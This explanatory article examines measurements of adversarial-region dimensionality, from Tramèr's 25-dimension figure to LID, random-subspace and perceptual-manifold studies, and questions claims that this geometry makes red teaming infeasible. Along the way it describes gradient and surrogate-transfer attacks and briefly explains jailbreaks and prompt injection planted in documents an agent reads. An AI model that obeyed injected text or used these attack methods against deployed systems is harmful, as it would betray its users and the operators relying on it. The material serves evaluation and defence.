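# What the measured dimensionality of adversarial regions implies for the limits of red teaming

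## What is the argument from adversarial geometry to the limits of red teaming?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually only slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the standard illustration, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces from earlier work, an image network correctly labels a photograph of a panda. The same network labels the picture a gibbon, with high confidence, after the addition of a pattern so faint that it has to be amplified in the printed figure. Research on such attacks is older than deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces it back to 1988, and by 2004 researchers had shown the same weakness in spam filters.

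Inputs that make a network fail tend to lie in connected regions rather than in scattered pockets. Each region has a size and a number of dimensions, which are the independent directions in which it extends. Red teaming is the deliberate search, by people or programs, for inputs that make a system fail. Some security researchers argue that the regions of failing inputs have too many dimensions for any red team to cover.

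### A handwritten seven

A network that reads the digits on bank cheques might receive each digit as a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, where each pixel is a number between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Each image is then a list of 784 numbers, or a point in a space of 784 dimensions. The number of dimensions of this space is called the ambient dimension. A set of images within the space can have a much lower intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent ways to move within the set. For example, sliding one handwritten 7 sideways, tilting it and thickening its stroke by different amounts produces a set of images. Three numbers specify any image in this set, so its intrinsic dimension is three, even though each image still consists of 784 values.

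An attacker who may redraw the image freely can turn the 7 into a 1, and the network's answer of "1" would then be correct. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), which is the largest change an attacker may make. Its meaning depends on how they measure distance. One common measure is the largest change to any single pixel. With ε = 0.1, the attacker may change all 784 pixels at once by up to 0.1 each. Another is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With ε = 5 on this measure, the attacker can turn 25 pixels from black to white, since √25 = 5, or shift every pixel by about 0.18. The two budgets allow different sets of images, so a failing region measured under one is not the same region as one measured under the other.

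The network in effect divides its 784-dimensional space into ten zones, one for each digit, and the surface on which its answer changes is the decision boundary. An adversarial example lies across that boundary from the original 7, though a person still sees a 7. Random speckle seldom crosses the boundary, because it is usually much closer in some directions than in most others. Attackers use the gradient of the loss to find a short way across. The loss measures how far the network's output is from the right label, and training reduces it. The gradient at a given image is a list of 784 numbers, one per pixel, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel brightens. Changes that line up with the gradient raise the loss fastest.

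The adversarial region around this 7 is the set of all images within the budget on which the network fails. An adversarial subspace is the space spanned by several mutually perpendicular changes that each cause a failure. Perpendicular means that no change contains any part of another, as when each change touches entirely separate pixels. Two such changes span a plane of possible mixtures, and twenty-five span a 25-dimensional space. Researchers have to test the mixtures to find out whether they also make the network fail.

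Computing the gradient requires access to the network's internals, which the bank presumably keeps private. Attackers can instead train their own digit reader, called a surrogate, and alter the 7 so that the surrogate misreads it. If the bank's network also misreads the image, the attack has transferred. Transfer is one of the main methods of black-box attack, in which the attacker cannot inspect the target's parameters.

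### Red teaming and what it counts

The same bank may run an assistant built on a large language model, which attackers target with text. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes the model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material that an AI agent reads, such as a letter that arrives with a payment, and the agent obeys the text as an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues call this "indirect" prompt injection and use "prompt injection" for a wider class of attacks. Neither jailbreaks nor prompt injections have a natural perturbation budget. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that researchers on language models almost always leave the attacker's search space unbounded, since any input might draw out a forbidden answer. Success is also harder to judge than when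 a network misreads a 7, because people disagree over whether a paragraph is harmful.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to Prussian war games of the early nineteenth century, played on tabletops with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. Cold War simulations in the United States kept the colours, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency began to use red teams on classified systems. In AI the term now means structured testing for flaws, often with an attacker's methods. Majumdar and colleagues want it to cover more than that, including asking early on whether a system needs AI at all. They also say that no amount of testing before release can anticipate every problem. Most people in security would accept that claim without any geometry, but the geometric argument is meant to establish a stronger one.

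Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which an attack works. The choice between the two matters a great deal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 0.89 and a rival 0.31 on the same model. The first method had 392 tries at each harmful request, and the rival had one. If a request gets through one time in a hundred, the chance of it getting through at least once in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. They also sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat and sampled fifty replies to each at a setting that makes replies highly variable. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. So a high success rate can reflect the number of tries as much as the quality of the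 method. It also doesn't measure coverage, because a thousand successes may all be small variations on one flaw.

### Four meanings of "coverage"

One objection to red teaming is that a red team cannot cover the ways a system fails. The strength of this objection depends on what "cover" means, and the cheque reader shows how much the meanings differ.

Pointwise coverage, the strictest kind, requires every failing image within the budget to lie within a stated distance of some image the red team tried. If that limit is a straight-line distance of 1, every failing version of the 7 must be within 1 of an image the team tried. The number of tests needed can grow very fast with the dimension of the failing region, which is why the measurements of dimension seem to matter so much.

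Technique coverage counts kinds of attack and ignores distances. Suppose the bank's red team works from a list of ten techniques, including tilting the digit, adding speckle, following the gradient and transferring attacks from a surrogate. If it tries eight, its technique coverage is 80%. If only four of the ten work, one could also report 40%, so readers need to know whether the figure counts techniques tried or techniques that worked. Both figures depend on the list, which omits any attack nobody has thought of.

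Probability coverage weights failures by how often they occur. Suppose the network misreads 100 sevens in a year's cheques, and 90 of them have a bar through the stem. A red team that discovers the barred seven has found 90% of the failures by probability, even though it has tested almost none of the individual points in the failing region. That figure holds only for the stated source of inputs, here a year of ordinary customers, and a forger would send different sevens. So Chouldechova and colleagues ask testers of language models to specify a distribution of attack goals before they compute any success rate. Real attackers also may not resemble the ones in research papers. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped,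 masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

The least demanding aim is to find one failure if any exists. One misread 7 is enough to show that the cheque reader can fail, and the red team doesn't need to know what share of the failures it represents. Chouldechova and colleagues describe much red teaming as a kind of "existence proof" that finds problems nobody had anticipated, and they consider it valuable even when it doesn't try to measure anything.

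### The argument of Cox and Bunzel

The clearest statement of the geometric case is a short paper of November 2025, Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*. Susanna Cox works on the OWASP AI Exchange, an open project on AI security guidance, and Niklas Bunzel is at the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology in Germany. Their starting point is practical. The EU's AI Act and the emerging standards on AI security require companies to show how exposed their systems are, and existing tests, in their view, deal poorly with attacks that transfer from a surrogate the tester has never seen. Set out in order, the reasoning runs:

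1. Adversarial examples lie in large connected regions, and the adversarial subspaces of those that transfer have about 25 dimensions.
2. The more dimensions such subspaces have, the more likely it is that the subspaces of two models overlap, and attacks from the overlap work on both.
3. Full test coverage means finding all the overlaps between the target's subspace and those of other models.
4. Nobody can feasibly find them all.
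5. Full coverage is therefore infeasible.

The first two premises come from *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), which got the figure of 25 by counting perpendicular changes that transferred between two small digit-reading networks. The third premise is a definition of full coverage, and Cox and Bunzel state it conditionally, saying that if coverage requires this, then it "may be infeasible". Their requirement is closest to pointwise coverage, since every overlap counts however rarely anyone would encounter it, though they don't specify how close a test has to come.

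Cox and Bunzel offer two supports for the fourth premise. The first is earlier work by Ambra Demontis and colleagues, which links transfer to the size of the target's gradients, the alignment between the surrogate's gradients and the target's, and the variability of the surrogate's loss. A tester would have to evaluate all of these for each model, and Cox and Bunzel expect the combinations to become unmanageable. The second is a proof by Hu Ding and colleagues that fitting a simple classifier when some of the data are outliers is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. The proof concerns defending a model against corrupted training data, whereas the cheque forger alters the input to a finished network, so it applies to the premise only by analogy. Neither support includes a calculation of how many tests 25 dimensions would require.

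The paper contains no experiments and considers convolutional networks, the standard design for images. The abstract states without qualification that exhaustively exploring a high-dimensional input space is computationally infeasible, but the body says only that it "may be infeasible" and then concludes that the evidence casts doubt on "full or even adequate coverage". The word "adequate" makes the conclusion much broader, because a bank might accept far less than full coverage.

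### Testing with surrogates

Cox and Bunzel still recommend testing. They reason that if a tester cannot find every overlap, the next best option is to attack the target from surrogates whose adversarial subspaces differ from one another, so that the tests repeat each other as little as possible. They say that checking directly whether two subspaces overlap is not currently feasible, so they use the similarity between the networks as a proxy.

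Their measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). To compute it, you run the same images through two networks and record their activations, the internal numbers each network produces on the way to its answer. Then, for each network, you tabulate how similar its activations are for every pair of images. CKA compares the two tables and gives a score from 0 to 1. Two digit-recognition networks will tend to score high if both have similar activations for barred and plain sevens, and very different activations for sevens and eights.

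The bank would then test its cheque reader with attacks built on at least three surrogates, and preferably five or more, including at least one very similar to the target and at least one dissimilar. Cox and Bunzel suggest rough thresholds of a CKA score of 0.55 or above for the similar group and 0.35 or below for the dissimilar one, because most pairs of convolutional networks in an earlier study by Bunzel and a colleague scored between 0.32 and 0.57. Attacks from a dissimilar surrogate should transfer less often, so part of the bank's effort would go into attacks that it expects mostly to fail. The bank would end up with a few transfer rates from deliberately varied surrogates, which Cox and Bunzel propose to turn into a risk estimate by regression. They do not set out the regression, and they do not show that the varied surrogates find failures that randomly chosen ones would have missed.

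### From image networks to all AI systems

Cox has since applied the argument much more widely. In an interview on a company podcast, GlobalDots' *AI Red Teaming Isn't Enough*, Cox describes the adversarial subspace as a box attached to every model, which holds all the attacks that will work against it. Cox argues that the box is too large for anyone to search, so a red team that sends thousands of prompts to a language model and blocks the ones that succeed has not provided meaningful security. A penetration test of an ordinary computer system, by contrast, can find most of the relevant attacks. Cox advises starting with a threat model, a statement of who might attack the system and how, and using it to decide what to test.

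*AI Red Teaming Has A Subspace Solution* (Cox, 2026), a newsletter issue published in May, uses the 25-dimensional subspace to criticise AI red teaming in general and offers the surrogate method as the replacement. The steps are those of the 2025 paper: gather surrogates, compare them, keep a wide range, and test how well attacks on each one transfer to the others. However, Cox writes, "Any AI system can be mapped this way," whereas the paper says that "mapping subspaces is likely infeasible" and introduces the surrogates for that reason. The newsletter reports no new measurement that would account for the difference. For language-model systems, it also describes a variant that analyses the system's written guardrails instead of comparing networks, which removes the step meant to track the overlap of subspaces. A June issue, *NIST Published The Mathematical Proof Of My AI Security Work* (Cox,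 2026), repeats the claim about mapping and adds an argument from mathematical logic that does not depend on dimensions.

The argument draws a conclusion about red teaming from a count of dimensions in digit images, and it holds only if several conditions are met. The figure of 25 must apply beyond the networks on which Tramèr and colleagues obtained it. A subspace found around individual inputs must represent the whole set of attacks that work against a model. High dimensionality must make the necessary number of tests infeasible, and some failures must remain however well developers train the model. What is true of images under a perturbation budget must also be true of prompts, which have no such budget. Red teaming must require pointwise coverage, or something close to it, so that covering known techniques or the most likely failures is not enough. Adequate coverage must also be so close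 to full coverage that a team unable to achieve full coverage cannot achieve adequate coverage either.

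## Where does the figure of 25 dimensions come from?

Before 2017, researchers knew that adversarial regions have at least two dimensions and fill a negligible share of all possible inputs. Tramèr and colleagues wanted to count the mutually perpendicular changes that make a network fail on each image, and they expected the count to help explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

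### From the loss to a count of directions

Their most productive method, the gradient-aligned adversarial subspace (GAAS), approximates the loss, a complicated function of all 784 pixel values, as a tilted plane close to a given image. On this plane, a change r to the image raises the loss by g·r, where g is the gradient. This product equals the length of r times the length of g times the cosine of the angle between them.

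Suppose the cheque reader misreads a certain 7 once its loss has risen by γ (gamma). An attacker who can move the image a straight-line distance of at most ε gets the largest rise by moving it the full distance along the gradient. That rise is ε‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length. If it is well above γ, the attacker can also cause the misreading by moving the image in a direction only partly aligned with the gradient. GAAS looks for as many such directions as possible, all perpendicular to one another.

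Let α (alpha) be the fraction of the full gradient step's effect that each change has to achieve. Each change must raise the loss by γ, and the full step raises it by ε‖g‖, so

α = γ / (ε‖g‖).

Tramèr and colleagues prove that, for α between 0 and 1, the largest possible number k of perpendicular changes is

k = min(⌊1/α²⌋, d),

where d is the ambient dimension, here 784, and the half-brackets mean rounding down.

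The upper limit follows from Pythagoras' theorem. The squared lengths of the gradient g's components along k perpendicular directions add up to at most ‖g‖². If each component has length at least α‖g‖, then kα²‖g‖² ≤ ‖g‖², so k cannot exceed 1/α². It also cannot exceed d, because a space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions.

There are always k directions available because you can rotate a k-dimensional cube to line up its diagonal with any gradient. In three dimensions, the three edges that meet at the diagonal's starting corner are perpendicular, and they all make the same angle with the diagonal. A step along any edge achieves 1/√3, or about 58%, of what an equally long step along the diagonal would. In k dimensions the share is 1/√k, so with 25 directions, each step achieves one fifth of what an equally long step along the gradient would.

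One version of the paper prints the fraction for α upside down. The inverted fraction can't be right, because it exceeds 1 whenever the full gradient step does more than enough to fool the network, and the lemma covers only values up to 1. In a verbal summary, Tramèr and colleagues also say that the number of directions grows with γ and shrinks as ε increases, which is backwards. The correct α gives k = ε²‖g‖²/γ², before rounding and capped at d. *D4* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2022), a paper on detecting deepfake images, also states the bound in this form.

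On the tilted plane, the decision boundary lies at a distance of γ/‖g‖ along the gradient. The count is therefore the square of a ratio, the budget divided by the distance to the boundary. If the boundary is at a distance of 1 from our 7, the formula gives:

| Budget ε | Share of the full gradient step needed, α | Perpendicular changes, k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 0.4 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 25 |
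| 10 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 400 |
| 28 or more | 0.036 or less | 784 |

Doubling the budget quadruples the count until it reaches 784. The bottom rows are unrealistic, since a change of length 28 can turn an entirely black image white. Still, the same network and the same value of 7 can give any count from 1 to 784, depending on how large a change the attacker may make. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) uses a different kind of measurement and finds a related trade-off between budget and dimension.

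### The counts for digits and malware

The tilted plane gives only candidate changes. Tramèr and colleagues did not always know which γ would cause a misreading, so they tried several values, built a set of perpendicular changes for each and ran the altered images through the network. They kept the set that caused the most misreadings. Their results therefore count only the changes that fooled a network, and each count is a minimum because a better search might find more.

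Most of the experiments used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits in the 28-by-28 format of the cheque example. The main pair of networks was fully connected, meaning every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The source network, on which the team built the changes, had two hidden layers, and the target had four. The budget was a straight-line length of 5. The team also tried two other search methods on fully connected networks and repeated GAAS on a pair of convolutional networks.

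| Networks | Search method | Average number of changes that fooled the source | Average number that also fooled the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | GAAS | 44.28 | 24.87 |
| Fully connected | Search within a linear zone | 2.58 | 0.45 |
| Fully connected | Curved approximation | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Convolutional | GAAS | 15.18 | 2.24 |

The figure of 25 is the 24.87 in the first row, rounded. It is an average, and the count varied widely between images. The most vulnerable images had more than 200 perpendicular changes that fooled the source model.

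The other search methods found far fewer directions. The curved approximation adds second-order terms to the tilted plane, and the team gave the source network smoother units for this test so that those terms would not be zero. The best change this method found was almost exactly the gradient step, and the best one perpendicular to it did not fool the network. The linear-zone search relies on many networks being exactly linear in a small zone around each image. It found 47 directions for the most vulnerable image but fewer than three on average, and for 70% of images none of its successful changes transferred.

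Tramèr and colleagues also tested mixtures of the GAAS changes. Random mixtures of length 5 fooled the fully connected source 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time, so the changes belong to one continuous region. On the tilted plane, this result can hold only for mixtures that add a positive amount of each change, because reversing a change lowers the loss.

The convolutional networks were harder to fool. Mixtures fooled the source network 80% of the time and the target network 63%, and only about two perpendicular changes per image transferred. Cox and Bunzel write about convolutional networks but quote the figure for the fully connected pair.

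An appendix covers DREBIN, a collection of Android apps labelled as malicious or harmless. Each app is a list of 1,000 yes-or-no features, selected from about 500,000, and the attacker may flip up to ten. Gradient steps are poorly suited to yes-or-no features, so the team ranked the features by their influence on the output and divided the most influential ones into separate groups. Changes to different groups are perpendicular because the groups share no features. At least one group worked for 89% of the apps. On average, 42 groups fooled the source model and 22 of those also fooled the target model, whereas flipping ten random features caused no more errors than usual. The similarity between 22 and 25 means little because the budget and the way of counting were different. The team also did not check that every altered malicious app would still be harmful.

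### Close boundaries and a generous budget

A change that fools two networks moves the image across both of their decision boundaries, so Tramèr and colleagues measured how far apart those boundaries are along adversarial, random and other directions from each image. On average, the image was further from the first model's boundary than the two models' boundaries were from each other. This held even for some models of quite different types, although the gaps between boundaries were much larger when the team used a support-vector machine, an older kind of classifier, to build the adversarial changes.

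The budget of 5 was more than three times the average distance to the boundary in adversarial directions, which was at most about 1.64. At that budget, a single step along the gradient fooled the four-layer network every time. An attacker who overshoots one boundary by that much will usually cross a neighbouring one as well. The excess budget also raises the number of adversarial directions, since the tilted-plane formula gives only one when the budget equals the distance to the boundary.

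A high dimension alone doesn't ensure that adversarial changes transfer between networks. Two networks with unrelated gradients could each have 44 perpendicular adversarial changes, yet a change built on one would typically have very little effect on the other. Transfer also requires the networks to have similar boundaries, which can't be determined by counting the changes on only one of them.

Tramèr and colleagues also asked whether adversarial examples always transfer between two models that are both accurate and both easy to fool. They found that this holds for some simple models. They trained several models to tell 3s from 7s, then shifted each digit by a distance of 4 towards the average image of the other class, using no information about any particular model. The shift cut the accuracy of a linear model from 98.2% to 39%, and that of a quadratic model, which can also use products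 of pixel values, from 99.3% to 51%. The accuracy of a convolutional network fell only from 99.9% to 76%. Their analysis implies that any accurate pair of linear and quadratic models for this task will share some adversarial examples.

They then altered the data to create a counterexample to the hypothesis. They gave two central pixels opposite signs in every 3 and matching signs in every 7, so the product of the two pixels identifies the digit perfectly. A quadratic model can use this product, but a linear model cannot, so it still relies on the digit's shape. Both models remained easy to fool, the linear one by ordinary gradient changes and the quadratic one by flipping the sign of one central pixel, but neither attack worked on the other model. On the original digits, gradient attacks had transferred between the two types of model more than 60% of the time. An attacker can fool both models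 by combining the two changes, but has to know about both weaknesses.

The altered digits are artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any natural dataset behaves the same way. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) later found transfer failing on ordinary images, though for a different kind of attack. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, they trained ten image networks that differed only in their random starting point. Changes to the images transferred well, while changes to the networks' internal activations fooled the networks they were designed for but mostly failed on the others.

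To explain the difference, Gupta and colleagues consider two networks that give identical answers to every input but store their internal activations in coordinates rotated at random relative to each other. Any altered image fools both equally. An attack on the first network's activations has, on average, about √(2/(πH)) of its original effect on the second, where H is the number of internal values, and is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. With 512 values, that fraction is about 3.5%, and extra dimensions make transfer less likely in this setting.

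### What the number measures

The count of 25 describes how wide the adversarial region is. The region itself has all 784 dimensions of the space around it, because a network that misclassifies an image by a clear margin also misclassifies every image close enough to that one, whichever pixels differ. On the tilted plane, the successful changes of length ε are those within a certain angle of the gradient. For a count of 25, that angle is about 78 degrees, since its cosine is one fifth. Almost every direction in 784 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so a random change of the same length would fall within the 78 degrees only about once in a hundred million tries.

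*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up from the same year, suggests "cone" as a more accurate term than "subspace", because every subspace includes the option of changing nothing, and the unaltered image is not adversarial. It also notes that the cone's dimension varies with the perturbation budget.

The follow-up extends the method to budgets that limit how much any single pixel value can change, and applies it to 500 photographs. On a standard network, the method found more than 50 perpendicular adversarial directions for 30% of the photographs. The follow-up also tests a network trained to resist one-step gradient attacks. At the two larger of three budgets, the method found no adversarial directions for about 80% of the photographs, but it found at least 90 for most of the rest, and the search stopped at 100.

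A photograph with a count of zero could still be vulnerable to attack. The training had made the loss surface curve sharply around each image, so the gradient no longer pointed towards the failures, and a method that follows the gradient missed them. Attacks built on other networks still worked, and the strongest raised the trained network's error rate from 22% on unaltered photographs to 40.8%.

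Developers can also lower the count deliberately. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, trained groups of five networks on small colour photographs and penalised similar gradients within each group. Using GAAS, they found fewer perpendicular adversarial changes than in ordinary groups at all three limits they tested on the size of a change, although accuracy on unaltered photographs fell by a few percentage points. Hooda and colleagues prove a related result for deepfake detectors that each examine a separate part of an image's frequency spectrum. If an attacker has to fool all n detectors, and the detectors are about equally sensitive, the maximum number of perpendicular changes falls by a factor of n.

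The figure of 25 dimensions is therefore an average for one pair of small digit-classifying networks, attacked with one method at one budget, and not a property of neural networks in general. A different design, training method or budget can raise or lower the count. In the original experiments, switching to convolutional networks was enough to reduce it to about two.

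## What do other measurements of adversarial dimension find?

Any continuous classifier that makes even one confident mistake has an adversarial region with the full dimension of its input space, for the same reason that the region around the 7 has all 784 dimensions. By the strict definition, a digit reader with one small flaw and one that almost any attack can fool both have adversarial regions of 784 dimensions. Researchers who report a smaller number are measuring something else, such as the region's width or how a sample of its points spreads out.

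### The spacing of neighbouring images

Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by 4, and doubling the radius of a solid ball multiplies its volume by 8. You can therefore work out the dimension of a shape from how fast its contents grow with the radius. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, applied this idea to adversarial examples by counting nearby data points instead of measuring volume. If F(r) is the share of the data within a distance r of an image, the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) at that distance is

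LID(r) = r × F′(r) / F(r),

where F′(r) is the rate at which F rises with r. If the LID is 2, widening the radius by 1% brings in about 2% more neighbours. The full definition takes the limit as r shrinks to zero. In practice, Ma and colleagues estimate the LID from an image's k nearest neighbours, at distances r₁ to rₖ:

LID ≈ −1 / (average of ln(rᵢ / rₖ)).

If four ordinary digits lie along a straight line, at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 from an unaltered 7 on the same line, the estimated dimension is 1.7. This is too high for a line because four neighbours are too few for an accurate estimate. If the 7 is then moved 3 units off the line at a right angle, the distances become 3.2, 3.6, 4.2 and 5, and the estimate rises to 4.2. The ordinary digits still lie on a line, but their distances from the 7 are now more similar, as they would be in a space of more dimensions.

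Ma and colleagues argue that, in theory, the LID at an adversarial example equals the dimension of the adversarial region around it. However, they estimate LID from the example's distances to ordinary training images, typically the nearest 20 in a random batch of 100. The estimate therefore describes how ordinary data lie around the example, and a high value mainly indicates that the example is off the surface on which the data lie. In their illustration, the estimated LID is 4.36 for an adversarial example and 1.53 for a normal one, although the two have identical scores on three measures of density.

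Ma and colleagues used LID to detect attacks. They computed it from the activations in each layer of a network, then trained a detector on these values to separate adversarial images from normal and randomly noisy ones. The detector generally beat earlier ones on five kinds of attack and three datasets.

Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) found in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* that the success of a detector based on this measure depended heavily on the attack. They varied how confidently wrong the attacker tries to make the network. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the detector caught 89% of the least confident examples from one well-known attack but only 43% of those at a middling confidence level, after training on the same attack and level in each case. When trained on all the levels together, it caught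 less than 45% at every level. They also tried attacks built on a different network. One of these fooled the target network on 98% of digit images, and the detector flagged only 31% of them.

An attack that pushes an image further past the decision boundary may well keep it in the same adversarial region, but the LID around the image can still change because its position relative to the ordinary data has changed. Estimates of dimension also depend on the space being measured. *GradID* (2025) hypothesizes that the gradients adversarial images produce in the network's weights have a lower intrinsic dimension than those produced by natural images, although studies of the images themselves often find a higher dimension for adversarial ones.

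### Attackers who control part of the input

In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Charles Godfrey and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory let a gradient-based attack change an image only within a random subspace V of the input space X. They usually choose V by picking pixels at random. They record how often the attack succeeds for different budgets and sizes of V.

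For most ways of measuring distance, they find that success depends on a single combination of the two:

ε × (dim V / dim X)^(1/q).

The exponent depends on the measure of distance. For straight-line length, q is 2, so the formula contains a square root. For a limit on the change to any single pixel value, q is 1. If a forger can alter only a random quarter of the pixels in our 7, they need twice the straight-line budget, or four times the per-pixel budget, to succeed as often as before.

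The result held for a small network on digits, a larger one on CIFAR-10 and a standard 50-layer network on ImageNet photographs. Success fell substantially only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the dimensions. The ImageNet network receives each photograph as 150,528 numbers, so an attacker who controls about 15,000 of them, chosen at random, can still fool it.

Godfrey and colleagues derive the formula from a linear classifier, which has the same geometry as the tilted plane that Tramèr and colleagues used. A random subspace with d of the n dimensions contains, on average, a share d/n of the gradient's squared length. The best step within the subspace therefore moves the input about √(d/n) as far toward the boundary as a full gradient step of the same length. If n is 784, the boundary is at a distance of 1 and the budget is 5, √(d/784) must be at least one fifth, so about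 31 random dimensions are enough.

On the tilted plane, this 7 also has 25 perpendicular adversarial changes, and 25 × 31 is roughly 784. Both numbers depend on the same ratio of budget to boundary distance, so neither is a fixed dimension of the adversarial region. The attacker needs 31 dimensions only if the subspace is chosen at random, since one dimension is enough if the attacker can choose the direction of the gradient.

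### Slices through a class region

Two planes in a room usually meet in a line, and a plane and a line usually meet at a point, but two lines usually miss each other. In general, two flat sets placed at random meet if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the space. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) uses this rule to estimate the dimension of a whole class region, such as all the images that a network confidently labels "cat".

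They take a training image from a class other than cat and cut a random flat slice of d dimensions through it. Within that slice, they use gradient descent to look for an image to which the network gives at least a 50% probability of being a cat. They repeat this with slices of different sizes to find the smallest d at which the search reliably succeeds. The estimated dimension of the cat region is the ambient dimension minus that d. CIFAR-10 images have an ambient dimension of 3,072 (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each). Slices of fewer than 72 dimensions were enough for every class, so every class region had an estimated dimension above 3,000.

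Class regions are curved and finite, unlike planes, so Fort and colleagues had to define what "dimension" means for them. They project the region onto a sphere around the starting image, as stars at different distances appear on the night sky. They take the Gaussian width of this projection, which is how far it reaches, on average, along a random vector. The square of the Gaussian width is the effective dimension. A flat set of n dimensions through the starting image has an effective dimension of about n. A theorem by Yehoram Gordon shows that random slices will probably miss a region if their dimension is too low for the region's effective dimension.

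The search has no perturbation budget, and the projection discards distance, so a cat image far from the starting image counts as much as one right next to it. The class region also includes real photographs of cats. An effective dimension above 3,000 therefore shows that an attacker with no limit on distance can find a "cat" in almost any slice of moderate size, but it doesn't measure how many of those images lie within a small distance of the starting image.

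The estimates barely changed when Fort and colleagues retrained a network from a different random start. They rose with more training data and wider networks, and fell when the team trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. Networks with higher-dimensional class regions were also more robust to random noise and 15 other kinds of image corruption. Combining several networks was an exception, since it improved accuracy but lowered the dimension. Most of the combined networks have to assign an image to the class, which is harder in a low-dimensional slice.

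### Perceptual manifolds

Two of the same researchers later used dimension to explain why adversarial examples exist. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with a probability above a threshold, usually 90%. They argue that these sets have vastly more dimensions than the set of images people would recognise as belonging to the class. A set with so many dimensions would come close to every image, including photographs of other things, so an attacker could reach it with a small change.

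To sample the "cat" manifold, they begin with an image of uniform noise, in which every value is an independent random number between 0 and 1. They change it step by step in the direction that most increases the log-probability of "cat", and reset any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1. They stop when the probability passes the threshold. They use up to a million such samples per class and two estimators of dimension.

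The participation ratio counts the directions in which the samples vary substantially. Statisticians can choose perpendicular axes along which the samples vary independently of one another, in the sense of having no correlation. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along those axes, then

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Three equal variances give 3. Variances of 8, 1 and 1 give 100/66, or about 1.5, because most of the variation is along one axis.

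The two-nearest-neighbour estimator (2NN) uses the spacing between samples instead. For each sample, it divides the distance to the second-nearest sample by the distance to the nearest. If the samples come from a set of d dimensions, this ratio exceeds a value m with probability m⁻ᵈ. For example, the second neighbour is more than 10% further away than the first for 83% of samples in two dimensions, but for only 15% in twenty. The estimator finds the d that best fits the observed ratios. It needs exponentially many samples in high dimensions, so Salvatore and colleagues present their large 2NN figures as lower bounds.

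A standard CIFAR-10 network classifies 95% of unaltered test images correctly and none under strong attack. Its manifolds had a participation ratio of about 3,060 and a 2NN estimate of at least 500. For real photographs of a CIFAR-10 class, the participation ratio was about 10 and the 2NN estimate about 20. On ImageNet, a standard network's manifolds had participation ratios of over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs.

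The gap also appeared in CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image matches a caption. At CLIP's full input size, the participation ratio was over 135,000, and it was about the same for "a photo of a bedroom" as for a string of random letters. All the sampled images look like noise to a person.

The figure of 10 for real photographs conflicts with the 2022 paper by Fort and colleagues, which gives a participation ratio of 260 for CIFAR-10 classes. But 260 is inconsistent with another result in that paper, that about 98 directions account for 90% of the variance in each class. That result limits the participation ratio to at most 98/0.9², or 121. The paper's third estimate for the same photographs, based on Gaussian width, was 4.5.

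### The influence of the starting noise

Uniform noise varies equally in every direction, so its true participation ratio on CIFAR-10 is the full 3,072. If gradient ascent moves each noise image only slightly before the network becomes confident, the finished samples will have almost the same participation ratio as the noise.

A finite sample of pure noise scores a little less than 3,072. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that too few samples bias the participation ratio downwards. When the data include every feature, as images include every pixel, their approximation reduces to

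1 / measured ratio ≈ 1 / true ratio + 1 / number of samples.

A million samples of pure noise would therefore score about 3,063 at CIFAR-10's size and about 130,800 at ImageNet's. Salvatore and colleagues report about 3,060 and over 130,000 for the standard networks. Their figure for CLIP is slightly above the approximation's value for a million noise images, and the approximation does not explain the difference.

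The sample statistics in an appendix support the same conclusion. For standard networks, the variances cluster around 0.1, close to the variance of uniform noise (1/12, or about 0.083). The samples also contain coarse and fine detail in equal strength, and Salvatore and colleagues describe them as "effectively white noise". So the figure of 3,060 mostly measures the images from which the search began.

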